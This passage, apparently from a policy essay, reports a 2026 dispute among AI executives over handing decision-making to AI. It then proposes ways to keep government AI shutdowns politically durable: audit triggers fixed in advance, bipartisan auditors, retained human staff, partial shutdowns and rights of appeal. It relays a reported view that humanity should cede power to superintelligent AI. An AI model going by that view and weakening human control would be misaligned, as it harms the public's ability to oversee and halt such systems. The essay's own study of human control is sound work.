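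In November 2026, AI company leaders argued about ceding power to AI. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

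All three executives publicly supported human control, so a voter who followed any of them would get much the same cue. None of them leads a political party, which makes the dispute less likely to divide voters by party.

But Amodei also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Many public decisions involve both. For example, an AI that checks benefit claims is completing a task, but it is also governing if it can refuse them. A politician could therefore promise to keep humans in charge while handing AI one task after another, and supporters who liked the results might see no contradiction.

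### Designing a shutdown that people will still support

The evidence suggests several ways to keep people's loyalty to their own side from weakening human control of AI. These are inferences, and nobody has tested whether they would work.

A government could set the criteria for a shutdown before anyone knows whom the system favours. For example, the law could require the city to suspend its AI if an audit finds more errors than officials used to make, or a large unexplained gap between districts. The keen cyclist would accept this before the launch, when he expects to win half the time. He may try to repeal it later, so the law could also delay any change to the criteria until after the next election. Someone would still need the power to halt the AI for other reasons, because nobody can foresee every way it might fail.

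Voters may also care who decides to halt an AI system. The Federal Reserve experiment suggests that they respond to which party appointed an official, and they might see a halt ordered by their opponents as a political attack. An auditor appointed by both parties could reduce this suspicion, but the parties might not agree on anyone.

Agencies could keep enough trained staff to take over from the AI and practise working without it. Otherwise a legal power to halt the AI may be useless, as in the tax office that Wuttke and colleagues described. Keeping those staff would reduce the savings that made the AI attractive, so a government under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to let them go.

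Shutting down only part of an AI system should meet less resistance, because people who like its other decisions would lose little. For example, if an AI wrongly refuses claims from self-employed people, the agency could send only those claims to officials and let the AI continue with the rest.

Governments could also give each person a right to appeal to a human. The British respondents in the visa and parking experiments valued this right more than human involvement in the original decision. A claimant whom the AI has refused has a strong reason to appeal even if most voters are happy with the system, so appeals don't depend on people who benefit from the AI voting against their own interests.
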